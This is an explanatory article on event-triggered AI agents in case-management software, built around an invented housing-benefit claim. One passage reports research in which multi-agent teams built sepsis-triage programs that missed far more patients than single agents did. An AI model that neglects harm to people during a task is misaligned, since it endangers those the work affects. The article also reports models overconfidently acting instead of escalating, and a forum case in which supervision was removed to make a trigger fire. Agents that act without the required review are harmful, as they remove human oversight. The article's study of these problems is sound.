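# When an AI agent may act on a case without being asked: triggers, state checks and approval in case-management software

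## Case records and agents that start work on their own

Case-management software keeps a shared record of a matter that takes several people days, weeks or months to settle, such as a benefit claim, an insurance claim or a customer complaint. Traditionally, a member of staff opened the record, read it and decided what to do next. Vendors now sell AI agents that watch the record and start work when something in it changes, without being asked. This cuts waiting time, but it can also mean that nobody has looked at the case before the agent acts on it. This raises the question of what conditions must be met before an agent may act.

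### What a case is

A case is a proceeding in which people take actions about a subject, in a particular situation, to reach a desired outcome. The subject may be a person, a lawsuit or a business transaction. This definition closely follows the wording of *Case Management Model and Notation*, an industry standard for modelling such work from the Object Management Group (OMG), a computer-industry standards consortium.

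A case differs from a fixed workflow because nobody can write down the order of the steps beforehand. A payroll run has the same steps every month, so one flowchart can show them all. In a disputed insurance claim, the adjuster might ask for photographs, doubt the date of the damage after seeing them, and bring in an investigator whom nobody had planned to involve. UiPath's *Introduction to Case*, the manual for one commercial product, suggests as a rough test that designers consider case management when each step depends on the outcome of the last and no flowchart could cover all the routes. Analysts can still define tasks, deadlines and rules in advance, and a single task may itself be a fixed procedure.

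The case record is the file of fields, documents, notes and tasks on one matter, which many people and programs use at once. UiPath's *Maestro case management component dictionary* lists a creator who submits the matter, an owner who is accountable for it from start to finish, workers who complete tasks at particular stages, supervisors who can reassign those tasks, and specialists whom the others consult. AI agents, connectors to outside databases, and software robots that operate older systems also work on the case and can write their results to the record. A caseworker who reads a record at ten o'clock and acts on it at eleven may therefore miss changes that others made in between.

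OMG designed its notation assuming that people would make the decisions. Its *Common Meta-model and Notation for Modeling* describes an approach that helps with decisions by making suggestions but "keeps humans firmly in the driver's seat". This assumption doesn't hold for any step that an agent starts and finishes alone.

### Requests and events

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The tools are functions in other software that might fetch a case record, edit a field or post a letter. The ability to choose distinguishes an agent from older automation. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) reserves "automation" for software that executes predefined steps exactly as specified, and "autonomy" for agents that choose how to act within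 set limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, used a stricter test for inclusion, which required a product to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, have write access to a computer, and cope with instructions that leave gaps.

Most people have met agents through a chat window, where a human message starts the work. In *Introducing ambient agents*, written for the software company LangChain, Chase (2025) used "ambient" for agents that monitor a stream of events and may handle several at a time. Chase did not expect these agents to be fully autonomous and wanted people to review the riskier actions. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products they studied could already, once deployed, start work in response to an event such as a new email or a database change and carry out the task without human involvement.

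Someone who types "check whether this claimant's income has changed, and draft a letter if it has" supplies a goal, a time and a responsible person. They have decided that now is a sensible time for the task, and they will probably read the result and can answer for having asked for it.

A trigger is a rule that starts an agent when a given event occurs and a stated condition holds. It has to supply the goal, the start time and someone responsible in advance. Its designer writes the goal once for every case the rule will ever match, without having seen any of them. The event determines when the agent starts, which may be at three in the morning or while a caseworker is on the phone with the claimant. Responsibility is harder to settle. Staufer and colleagues point out that a deployed business agent is a joint product of the platform and the customer who configured it, and that neither can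 fully see or control what the other contributed. Unless someone has named an owner for the agent's work beforehand, people start looking for one only after something has gone wrong.

### A housing-benefit case

Housing benefit is a British payment towards rent, which local councils administer. Suppose a council's software numbers each saved version of a claimant's record, and the record is now at version 17. It shows a payment of £2,400, received through a payroll feed. The council's rule requires a review above £1,500 a month, so an agent starts work. It could file the notice in the record, send the claimant a letter asking for an explanation, or suspend the benefit. Meanwhile, other people and programs keep using the record.

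| Record version | What changed | Bearing on the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | The payroll feed adds a payment of £2,400 | The amount is above £1,500 a month, so the rule calls for a review |
| 18 | A caseworker notes that the payment was one-off redundancy pay | The £2,400 is not a monthly income, and the claimant has probably just lost a job |
| 19 | The software adds an audit entry | None |

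The council, its threshold and its agent are invented, but the payroll feed has a real counterpart. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) guide *Real Time Information awareness aid for local authorities* (2017) explains that employers must send income details to the British tax authority immediately after each payment. DWP's *A5/2018* (2018), a circular to councils, introduced a service that turns changes in those data into alerts on housing-benefit claims. The alerts prompt council staff to look at a claim and decide what to do, whereas in the invented case an agent does this. Housing benefit is in decline, and DWP's *A13/2025* (2025) covers an order that ends it for many working-age people outside temporary or specified accommodation.

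### One run, from event to log entry

A triggered run is one piece of agent work, from the event that sets off the trigger to the last action. Its eight steps are event, condition, reading the record, interpretation, proposed action, checks, effect and log entry. Each step can fail in its own way, and an early failure can leave every later step working correctly on a false premise.

An event is a recorded change, or a passage of time, that software can detect. Here it is the arrival of the £2,400 payment. The feed might deliver the payment late, deliver it twice or attach it to the wrong claimant. Duplicates have been a nuisance in housing benefit, where DWP found that cases were reappearing on its older payroll-matching lists because of delays in recording outcomes on councils' systems and in the data returns used for the match. An agent working from such a list would reopen questions that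 a caseworker had already closed. In UiPath, a repeated event can also start more copies of a task while the first is still running.

Next, ordinary software tests the condition. £2,400 is more than £1,500, so the run goes ahead. The test is predictable and takes little computing power, but it compares a single payment with a monthly threshold and cannot distinguish a salary from a lump sum. A condition that is too broad causes false alarms, where the agent acts without good reason, while one that is too narrow causes missed actions, where it fails to act when it should. DWP's first alert on changes in income covered only "stable" earners, those whose income had fluctuated at most once in the previous three months. That presumably spared staff many pointless alerts about people with irregular pay, but missed some real changes in their income. DWP planned to add rules for the "unstable" group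 later.

A designer can also let a language model decide from the flow of events whether to act. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with assistants that watch a person's activity on a desktop computer and offer help. The small model Qwen3-8B offered help on almost every occasion that called for it (99% recall), but most of its offers were unwarranted (15% precision). DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the opposite problem, missing nearly half of those occasions (52% recall). When a small separate program chose when to step in and which files or pages to draw on, Qwen3-8B's precision rose to 57% with recall still at 97%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recall rose above 97%. The results suggest that a model that can do a task well is not necessarily good at judging when to start it, though desktop help differs from benefits work and newer models may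 do better.

Once the condition holds, the agent reads the record, but it may read too little. A scanned letter may be illegible, a note may be in a part of the file that the agent cannot open, or the instructions may direct it only to the payment. Under DWP's *A2/2026* (2026), council staff doing a full case review must consider all current claim details and the evidence behind them, seek evidence from the claimant or a representative, and use any other available data. An agent that looks at one payment and one threshold has done far less than that. This may be enough for filing a notice, but it is surely not enough for stopping someone's rent money.

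OMG leaves version control to software vendors, and requires by default that any reference to an item in the record point to its latest version. That works for a rule that software evaluates in an instant, but it does not protect an agent that has copied version 17 into its working text and is still using it when the caseworker saves version 18. Information that was correct when the agent read it but has since changed is called a stale read.

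Interpretation is the step where the agent forms a view of the situation from what it has read. Version 17 supports the statement "the claimant received £2,400", but a model could easily infer that "the claimant now earns £2,400 a month", which the record does not support. The figure could also be redundancy pay, arrears, a bonus or an employer's typing error. A language model is useful at this step because it can make sense of free text such as the caseworker's note, which a numerical threshold cannot. However, its mistakes here are hard to spot because it can explain a wrong reading fluently.

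The agent proposes an action based on its interpretation, and that action may be too strong or too weak for the evidence. Suspending the benefit because of version 17 would treat a guess about income as a fact. If the agent only files the notice, a real change that someone should have reviewed could be missed. Products differ in how far they separate proposing an action from carrying it out. UiPath's case-managing agent, still in preview, only returns decisions, and a separate engine carries them out. *Agentic Case Management*, an article by the vendor Flowable, describes an agent that picks the next action within set limits, executes it and updates the record. Separating the two steps is useful because it provides a point at which to stop a bad proposal.

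Between the trigger and the action, the software should check whether the agent has permission for this action, whether the record still supports it, and whether a person has to approve it. A check can be missing or come too early. If a record passes at version 17 but the letter goes out at version 19, the check doesn't show that the record still supports the letter. Software may also drop the approval requirement because nobody asked for the work. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but that agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

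The effect is the lasting change the agent makes, inside the record, such as an edited field, or outside it, such as a letter or a stopped payment. Effects can fail halfway or happen twice. UiPath gives operators a command to rerun a failed task. If the task had sent a letter but failed to confirm it, that command could send the claimant a second letter.

The last step is the log entry. A useful entry gives the event, the version of the record that the agent read, its interpretation, the action and the authority for it. DWP asks councils to do something similar when staff handle alerts, recording progress and decisions in both the alert service and their own systems to leave a full audit trail. An entry can be missing, or it can describe what the agent proposed rather than what happened. Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether many of the business products allow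 monitoring of individual runs. In UiPath, a change that a task makes to a case field can trigger a rule, so writing results into the record at the end of one run can start the next.

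## Events and trigger conditions

A trigger has three parts: an event, a condition that software tests when the event occurs, and an action that follows if the condition is true. In the housing-benefit case, a payroll notice arrives (event), software compares the amount with £1,500 (condition), and the review agent starts (action). Good reasoning by the agent can't make up for a trigger that starts it twice, for the wrong reason or not at all.

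### From database rules to sentries

Event-condition-action rules are older than AI agents. A traditional database is passive and acts only when a user or program sends it a command. *Active Database Systems*, a 1999 survey by Paton and Díaz, gives the example of a railway that wants to add coaches to a train when few seats remain a month ahead. The railway could build the check into every booking program, but it would then have copies of the same rule in many places. It could instead run a separate program to check the bookings at intervals, but frequent checks would waste computing time, and with infrequent checks the railway would turn customers away. An active database stores the rule itself and tests it when the relevant data change. *The Architecture Of An Active Data Base Management System* (McCarthy and Dayal, 1989) described HiPAC, a research project that proposed writing such rules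 as event, condition and action.

An event can be a change to the data, a signal from outside the database or a particular time. Paton and Díaz also list composite events, such as something failing to happen within a stated interval. Casework often needs this kind because claimants don't always answer letters. A rule can omit the condition, in which case it runs every time its event occurs. It can instead omit the event, so that the software acts whenever the condition becomes true, whatever the cause.

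The database can change between the event, the software's test of the condition and the action. A simple database rule can avoid this by finishing within the same transaction (a group of changes that the database saves all at once) as the event. An AI agent works outside the transaction and takes much longer, so it may use data that is out of date.

OMG's case notation, whose current version dates from December 2016, uses the same form and calls the event ("on") and condition ("if") together a sentry. A sentry can have any number of events and at most one condition, but it must have at least one event or a condition. The action is the task the designer attaches it to. Once all the events have occurred and the condition is true, the sentry makes the task available or ends it, depending on whether the designer attached it to the task's entry or exit. In an example from Camunda, a vendor whose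 software implements the notation, a second task becomes available when the first is complete and a certain number exceeds 100.

For items in the case record, the standard events include creation, update, replacement and deletion. Timers cover the passage of time and can start counting from another event. Two triggers for the housing-benefit case, with an invented deadline of 14 days, would look like this:

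```
on   the payroll feed adds an income notice to the record
if   the amount is above ÂŁ1,500
do   start the review agent

on   14 days pass after the council sends its letter
if   the record contains no reply
do   create a task for a caseworker
```

OMG also separates enabling a task from starting it. An enabled task waits until a person starts it, whereas other tasks start automatically. The same sentry can therefore offer a task to a caseworker or start an agent without involving a caseworker. Flowable (2021) describes a model in which the same change of status starts different work depending on which stage of the case is active, so a payroll notice could start one task on a new claim and a different one on a claim already under review.

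### What administrators can set

Current products offer these three parts under different names. The comparison below draws on ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an AI agent* (2026), Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* for its agent-building tool Copilot Studio, and Microsoft's setup instructions for the Case Management Agent in its business software suite, Dynamics 365.

| | ServiceNow | Copilot Studio | Dynamics 365 Case Management Agent |
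| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | An event on a chosen table, a schedule or an email reply | An event in a connected program, or a recurring time | An incoming email, the end of a conversation, or a call from other software |
| Condition | At least one | Parameters that vary with the type of event | Optional conditions on each update rule |
| Action | Run the agent | Send the agent a message with data and instructions | Fill in fields, answer the customer, follow up, close the case |
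| Switch | One for each trigger | Publishing the agent | Activation of each update rule, and an automation level for each line of business |

ServiceNow tells administrators to turn on a trigger only once they are confident in how the agent runs. It also requires at least one condition, which is a sensible safeguard, although a condition that almost every record meets would satisfy the requirement.

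In Copilot Studio, a trigger's message to the agent can include instructions in addition to the agent's general ones, and Microsoft warns that conflicts between the two can cause errors. Microsoft's *Mission 10*, a training exercise, builds a trigger that fires for every new support ticket and tells the agent not to wait for user input. That is fine for an email saying that the ticket has arrived, but a council that copied the pattern for suspending benefit would have a rule that checked no conditions and involved no person. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that a new trigger doesn't take effect until the builder publishes the agent, and that the builder can first test the trigger by hand on a recorded event. These triggers long ran only with the builder's access rights, but a Microsoft notice that itelio republished announced a preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that run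 with the end user's rights.

Microsoft's Case Management Agent is closest to the housing-benefit example. Microsoft released it in April 2025 and extended it that July, in preview, to the whole life of a case. It has two modes for resolving cases and for following up and closing them. In the semi-autonomous mode, the agent suggests resolutions and drafts emails, which staff must review and approve. In the fully autonomous mode, it does the whole job without human intervention. Administrators can choose a level of automation for case resolution in each line of business: full automation, confirmation by staff, a shadow mode that records what the agent would have done without sending or changing anything, or off. This control is rather coarse, because a council using it would have to put "please send us your payslip" and "we have suspended your benefit" under the same setting.

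Updates to case fields follow separate rules, each with conditions and a list of fields. In Microsoft's example, the agent updates the product, priority and serial number only if the case category is "product defect". A rule without conditions applies to all channels, and if there are no rules, the agent updates nothing on its own. In Microsoft's earlier preview, the agent updated a default list of fields if the administrator had set no update rules, so anyone who learned the product then could easily misjudge what happens without rules now.

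Another setting is called "Allow AI agent to override human edits during autonomous updates". According to Microsoft's documentation, selecting it lets the agent overwrite fields that staff have edited. This can be useful, since a phone number that a caseworker typed in last year may be out of date. But suppose the caseworker has changed the income type to "redundancy", and the claimant then sends an email that mentions the £2,400. The agent could change the field back to "earnings" and undo the best-informed entry in the record. It would be safer to leave the setting off wherever staff correct fields by judgement, and better still to decide for each field whether the agent may overwrite it.

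### Events that arrive twice, late, out of order or never

Software often delivers an event more than once, because a sender that receives no confirmation must either resend the event or risk losing it. Some duplicates come from how a product detects changes. Microsoft's *Trigger flows when a row is added, modified, or deleted* explains that Dataverse, the database beneath many of the company's business applications, counts each update to a row separately, even if the values stay the same. In *Trigger Dataverse*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Gloetzinger describes a trigger that was meant to send an email for each new application but fired several times when a single row was added.

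The usual way to prevent repeated actions is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a field to "under review" is idempotent, but posting a letter isn't. To avoid posting the letter twice, the software builds a key that identifies the intended effect, stores it in a list that can't contain duplicates, and posts the letter only if the key is new.

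For the council, a reasonable key would combine the claim number, the employer's payment reference, the revision number of the notice and the action, such as "ask for an explanation". A corrected notice would then get a new key, while a repeated notice would keep the same one. A fingerprint of the whole incoming message wouldn't work, because two deliveries of one event can differ in technical details, as the two runs that Gloetzinger compared did. The claimant's name and the amount wouldn't work either, because two real payments of £2,400 in successive months would get the same key.

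A crash can cause an error whether the software stores the key before or after sending the letter. If it stores the key and then crashes before sending the letter, the claimant never gets one. If it sends the letter and crashes before storing the key, a rerun sends a second letter. To avoid both problems, the software can mark the key as pending and pass it to the mailing service, which can then refuse a repeat. This only works if the mailing service supports such keys, so it is worth checking before connecting an agent to it.

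Late events are genuine but out of date. The council might receive notice of a £2,400 March payment in June, after the claimant has lost the job, and the payment would still exceed the £1,500 threshold. Each notice therefore needs both a payment date and an arrival date. The condition should use the payment date, and the software should send old notices to a caseworker.

Events can also arrive out of order. Say an employer reports £2,400, then corrects it to £240, and the correction arrives first. Paton and Díaz describe two policies for networks where delays change the order. The software can process each event as it arrives, which is fast but sometimes wrong, or wait until every source has reported, which keeps the order but may block the rule for a long time if one source is down. If the sender can number its notices, a simpler remedy is for the software to ignore any notice with a lower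 number than the latest on record.

A short wait can also filter out changes that are quickly reversed. Starburst, one of the research databases in the survey, triggered its rules on the net effect of a set of changes, so a row inserted and then deleted counted as no change. If the council's trigger waited an hour, many typing errors and their corrections would cancel out before an agent started. But waiting can cause errors when a rule needs two events. Camunda explains that the event part of a sentry stays fulfilled once the event has occurred, whatever happens to the item later. If the payroll feed adds a notice and withdraws it before the second event arrives, the notice still counts, so the condition has to test that the notice still exists.

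Missing events are the hardest to notice because an agent that never started leaves no run to inspect. Some gaps are built into the product. A scheduled trigger in ServiceNow takes ten records by default, so if 60 claims meet the condition, one run leaves 50 untouched unless an administrator has raised the limit. Triggers for ServiceNow's playbooks, which guide staff through a process, fire only for changes that users make interactively, so an update from a payroll feed would not set them off.

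Other failures to trigger look like faults. In *ServiceNow AI Agent Trigger Issue*, a post on the vendor's forum, YashKumarV (2025) reported that a second run on the same record failed silently, and the log showed that an earlier conversation about that record was still open. The original trigger had not fired while the agent's tools were in supervised mode, and it began to work once they were set to autonomous. One user's account doesn't establish the cause, but it shows how someone trying to fix a trigger that doesn't fire can end up removing human supervision.

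To catch missing events, the council can run a nightly sweep, a query for records that meet the condition but have no matching run. This brings back the delay of the railway's polling, but a backup can be slow. The sweep should use the same idempotency keys as the trigger so that it doesn't repeat finished work. It can't find notices that never reached the record, so the council also needs a timer that alerts staff if a working claimant's monthly payroll notice doesn't arrive.

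### Conditions that test the wrong thing

Reliable event delivery doesn't fix a condition that compares a single payment with a monthly threshold, as the council's does. The condition needs to test fields that hold the information the rule depends on, which here would be the type of payment and the average monthly income.

A subtler mistake is to test a level where the rule is about a change. Paton and Díaz give a rule that warns an air traffic controller when two aircraft come within a set distance. It requires that the new distance is below the limit and the old distance was above it, so the controller gets one warning when the aircraft cross the limit, and not another with every new position. The council's condition would be true of every notice for as long as the claimant earned more than ÂŁ1,500, and would start a new review each month. An improved version might read:

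```
on   the payroll feed adds or corrects an income notice
if   the notice is for regular earnings
     and the claim is in payment
     and average monthly income was ÂŁ1,500 or less before this notice
     and is above ÂŁ1,500 with it
do   start the review agent
```

The columns the trigger monitors also matter. If it fires on any change to the record, the audit entry that creates version 19 will start the agent. Microsoft Dataverse lets the builder specify which columns to monitor, but the trigger still fires if a program writes the existing value back to one of them. Comparing the old value with the new one also handles this case.

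The improved rule will miss a pay rise that an employer has labelled as a one-off payment. Staff can find out how often this happens by running the condition over last year's notices and counting the real changes it would have missed. They can also count how many of the reviews it would have started ended in no change. Microsoft's Case Management Agent comes with a simulation that compares the agent's predictions with the actual values in up to 100 past cases. The simulation measures how well the agent fills in fields, so the condition that starts the agent needs a separate test.

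### Bulk imports and loops

A trigger that works well on single changes can cause serious problems when a council loads new rents for 8,000 tenants in one evening. Paton and Díaz distinguish rules that run once for each change from rules that run once for a whole set of changes. Case triggers should usually be the first kind, because each claimant's situation is different, but an import needs a rule that runs once for the whole set. The agent could then report that 8,000 rents have changed and ask staff what to do.

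Some products reduce the risk by default. ServiceNow's playbook triggers do not fire for records that arrive through an XML file or an update set, which is a package of changes moved between copies of the system. In Copilot Studio, triggers that fire too often can exceed the customer's quota, and Microsoft may then slow the service. The slowdown protects the service but is not based on which claimants should wait.

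A council can do better by setting its own rate limit. If 40 reviews start on a normal day, the software might stop at 200 and alert an administrator, since an import is a more likely cause than 200 pay rises. Events above the limit should wait in a queue, because discarding them would mean missing cases that need action. Before a planned import, administrators can switch off the triggers, then run the nightly sweep once they have checked the imported data.

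Loops arise when an agent's own update meets a trigger's condition. For example, the review agent updates the income field, which starts the review agent again, and this repeats until someone stops it. Two agents can also trigger each other in turn. Paton and Díaz describe a way to find possible loops in advance by drawing a graph of the rules, with an arrow from one rule to another if the first can set off the second. Any cycle in the graph is a possible endless loop. The method can flag loops that never happen, because the rules' conditions may prevent them. For example, a rule that inserts the number 5 whenever a number above 10 arrives would form a cycle on the graph but stop after one step, because 5 doesn't meet its condition.

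An AI agent makes the graph denser. A fixed rule writes to the fields its author named, but an agent might write to any field it can access, so the graph needs an arrow from the agent to every trigger that monitors one of those fields. Limiting the agent's write access to two or three fields therefore helps prevent loops as well as improving security.

The simplest fix is to prevent an agent's output from triggering it again. Microsoft's *Dataverse triggers* advises builders to leave the columns a flow updates out of the list of columns that trigger it. ServiceNow's playbook triggers ignore all changes made by software, which is more thorough but would also exclude the council's payroll feed. A better rule for the council is to ignore changes from the agents' own accounts and accept those from the feed.

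When one agent is supposed to start another, a depth limit keeps the chain short. Each event records how many triggered runs led to it. A caseworker's edit has a count of zero, and if that edit starts an agent, the agent's own edit has a count of one. When the count reaches a set limit, such as three, the software stops the chain and gives the case to a person. This catches unforeseen loops, including those that pass through an outside system, if that system returns the count with its data.

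Software can also allow only one open run per record, which stops two copies of an agent from writing to the same claim at once. ServiceNow offers this for playbooks as "Only if not currently running", alongside options to run once in the life of a record, for each unique change or for every update. If the caseworker's note about redundancy pay arrives during a run and the software drops that event, the note will never start a run. The software should hold such events and start one follow-up run for all of them when the current run ends.

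### Several agents on one record

Agents with different triggers can work on the same case. One might set a claim's status to "under review" when a notice arrives, while another sets it to "awaiting evidence". The final status then depends on which ran last. ServiceNow warns that playbooks with identical filters on one table run in an unpredictable order, and it recommends giving each its own filter. Microsoft's Case Management Agent runs its update rules in the order the administrator lists them, which makes the result predictable but not necessarily right.

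It also leaves open which agent, if any, looks after the case as a whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team. In the software tasks, the team had a project manager and eight coders, all on the same model. The manager divided up the work, and in the basic version the coders could not message one another. Each agent had an event queue and started running when a new task or message arrived, much as a trigger starts an agent in case software. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and set-up.

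In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so no program could meet both goals, and each run showed which one the agents favoured. With the model Mythos Preview, the detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. Evidently, a good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, does not reliably predict what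 a team will do.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a model to mark whether any agent in each transcript had tested the finished program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the average gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 when the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, an 84% reduction. This is a statistical association. The marking model had to quote evidence, but it was also given the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its marks. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

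The remedies are better evidence because the researchers assigned them to the teams. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead plus a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system. On the sepsis task, teams with both caught a share of cases 32 percentage points higher than the ordinary team did, but on the recommender, Opus 4.6 teams with both were still 8 points behind a single agent. An ethics lead with authority over the team had a similar benefit when Opus 4.1 teams wrote consulting proposals.

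These agents were building programs and writing proposals, and all of them ran on Claude models, so the size of the effect may differ in casework. But the problem could well be worse in case software, because separate triggers divide the work and there may be no manager. One agent files the payroll notice, another drafts the letter and a third suspends the benefit. Each can follow its instructions while none checks whether a person who has just lost a job will still be able to pay the rent. The experiments suggest making one agent or caseworker responsible for the outcome of the whole case, with the power to stop the others.

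## When an event justifies acting, asking or waiting

A trigger firing shows that an event occurred and a condition held, but not that any particular action is warranted. The £2,400 notice in the housing-benefit case meets the council's rule for starting a review, which could reasonably end in a filed notice, a letter, a suspension or nothing. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count trigger conditions among the stored records that can license later behaviour. They warn that people rarely re-examine the authority or freshness of such records. The council set its threshold without having seen this case, so the trigger has to be followed by a separate decision about whether to act now, ask a person first or wait.

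### The expected-cost rule

The usual way of making this decision goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside Outlook. For each email the user opened, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

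Horvitz assigned a value to each possible outcome, such as opening the calendar for someone who didn't want it, and weighted each value by the outcome's probability. The program took the option with the highest expected value. This produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program waits below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

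The same idea is easier to apply to casework in terms of costs, if correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the action is right, meaning that a caseworker who knew all the facts would take it. Let W be the cost of acting wrongly, M the cost of a missed action, and A the cost of asking a reviewer, who for now always gives the correct answer. The expected costs are:

```
acting    (1 - p) x W
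waiting   p x M
asking    A
```

The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Let p be the probability that action is warranted, and let W, M and A be the losses from acting wrongly, missing a needed action and asking. Asking has a lower expected loss than acting when p is below 1 − A/W, and a lower expected loss than waiting when p is above A/M. If A is greater than WM/(W + M), asking is never the best option, and the agent should act when p exceeds W/(W + M) and otherwise wait.

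The table applies this to the council's three possible actions, with invented costs in arbitrary units.

| Action | W | M | A | Wait | Ask | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File the notice | 2 | 5 | 5 | p below 0.29 | Never | p above 0.29 |
| Send a letter | 20 | 30 | 5 | p below 0.17 | p from 0.17 to 0.75 | p above 0.75 |
| Suspend the benefit | 500 | 50 | 5 | p below 0.10 | p from 0.10 to 0.99 | p above 0.99 |

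For the suspension, if p is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.1 × 500 = 50 from acting, 0.9 × 50 = 45 from waiting, and 5 from asking. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore still ask. The expected loss from acting falls to that of asking only when (1 − p) × 500 = 5, or p = 0.99. Waiting and asking have the same expected loss when p × 50 = 5, or p = 0.10.

For the notice, asking carries a loss of 5, while acting carries a loss of at most 2, so asking is ruled out. Acting and waiting have the same expected loss when (1 − p) × 2 = p × 5, or p = 2/7, about 0.29. Above that threshold, the agent can file the notice even when it is probably unnecessary, because an unnecessary notice does little harm.

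A single event can justify one action and not another. At version 17 of the record, the probability might be 0.95 that filing the notice is right and 0.3 that suspending the benefit is, so the agent would file the notice and ask about the suspension. In version 18, the trigger fires in the same way, but the caseworker's note about redundancy pay might reduce the probability for suspension to 0.02. The loss from waiting is then 1 and the loss from asking is still 5, so the agent should wait rather than ask about the suspension.

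Horvitz also recommended that an uncertain program choose "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. For the council, this would mean asking the claimant about the payment instead of stopping the rent money.

### When the probability is wrong

The rule depends on how well p is calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the cases given 0.9 turn out to be right. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derived the same upper threshold, one minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, and proved that no other threshold minimises expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated. They also proved that any systematic bias, in either direction, raises the expected cost. An agent that overestimates p by five points will suspend benefits when the true probability is 0.94, where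 the expected cost of acting is 30, six times the cost of asking.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then measured this bias in eight language models. The models predicted human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films, and then chose whether to implement each prediction or escalate it to a person. Their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Their estimates of their own accuracy, which the researchers inferred from how often the models escalated, ranged from 76% to 97%. Of the 304 combinations of model and condition, 66% showed overconfidence.

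The models also differed in how accurate they had to be before they tended to act. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when its accuracy was 53%, and tended to act when its accuracy was higher. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B tended to escalate even when they were very likely to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. These are mostly small or ageing models, and current ones may be better calibrated. But because thresholds vary, a council that replaces its model could change how often benefits stop without review, even if it edits no rules.

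Stating the costs in the prompt helped only in some conditions. Adding that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct choices from 62% to just 64%. The share reached 79% when the researchers also switched on extended reasoning. For GPT-5-mini, the two changes together raised it from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost calculations gave almost perfect choices, but only when the prompt included the accuracy of the prediction. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio its choices were right only 48% to 68% of the time. The arithmetic is evidently easy to teach, and ordinary software could do it anyway. The difficulty is getting a reliable estimate of the prediction's accuracy.

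A threshold calculated from the harm of false alarms and missed help can perform worse than a fixed one when the probabilities are unreliable. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested several thresholds on an assistant that offers help with desktop work, using uncalibrated probabilities from Qwen3-8B. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave 92% recall and 72% precision, while a harm-based threshold gave 39% recall and 60% precision. A stricter threshold normally lowers recall and raises precision, so the drop in both suggests that the probabilities were a poor guide to which offers were wanted. After training designed to improve the probabilities and a correction to their scale, a harm-based threshold that also varied with the user's estimated need reached 99% recall and 77% precision.

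I think the rule is useful to a council even when p is a rough estimate, because many decisions don't depend on its exact value. For example, an agent should ask first if a suspension is anywhere from 30% to 80% likely to be right. Calibration matters most near the thresholds. The upper threshold for suspension is so high that the council would need a long record of outcomes to show that an agent had passed it, and without that record the agent should ask. Even a well-calibrated estimate can go out of date along with the record it came from.

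More computation can also help with borderline cases. Fu and colleagues had their assistant reason for longer only when its first estimate fell within 0.1 of the threshold. This affected about 11% of cases and raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 83% to 88%. Reasoning at length about every case scored 87%.

### Who bears the costs, and when

The formula adds up losses to different people. A wrongful suspension costs the claimant rent money, asking takes a caseworker's time, and a missed suspension costs the council public money. The council also chooses the value given to each loss. If it set the value for a wrongful suspension at 100 instead of 500, the threshold for acting would fall from 0.99 to 0.95, and at that threshold one suspension in 20 would be a mistake.

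Leaving the losses unstated doesn't remove this problem because, as Horvitz pointed out, a designer who picks a threshold directly is still assuming something about the value of the outcomes. Anyone can work out the assumed value from the threshold. If the agent may suspend benefits at 90% confidence and asking counts as a loss of 5, the council has valued a wrongful suspension at a loss of 50. Writing the figures down at least lets claimants' representatives dispute them. But some harms shouldn't enter the calculation at all. The council can forbid the agent to suspend a benefit, whatever the value of p, and apply the rule only to the actions it permits.

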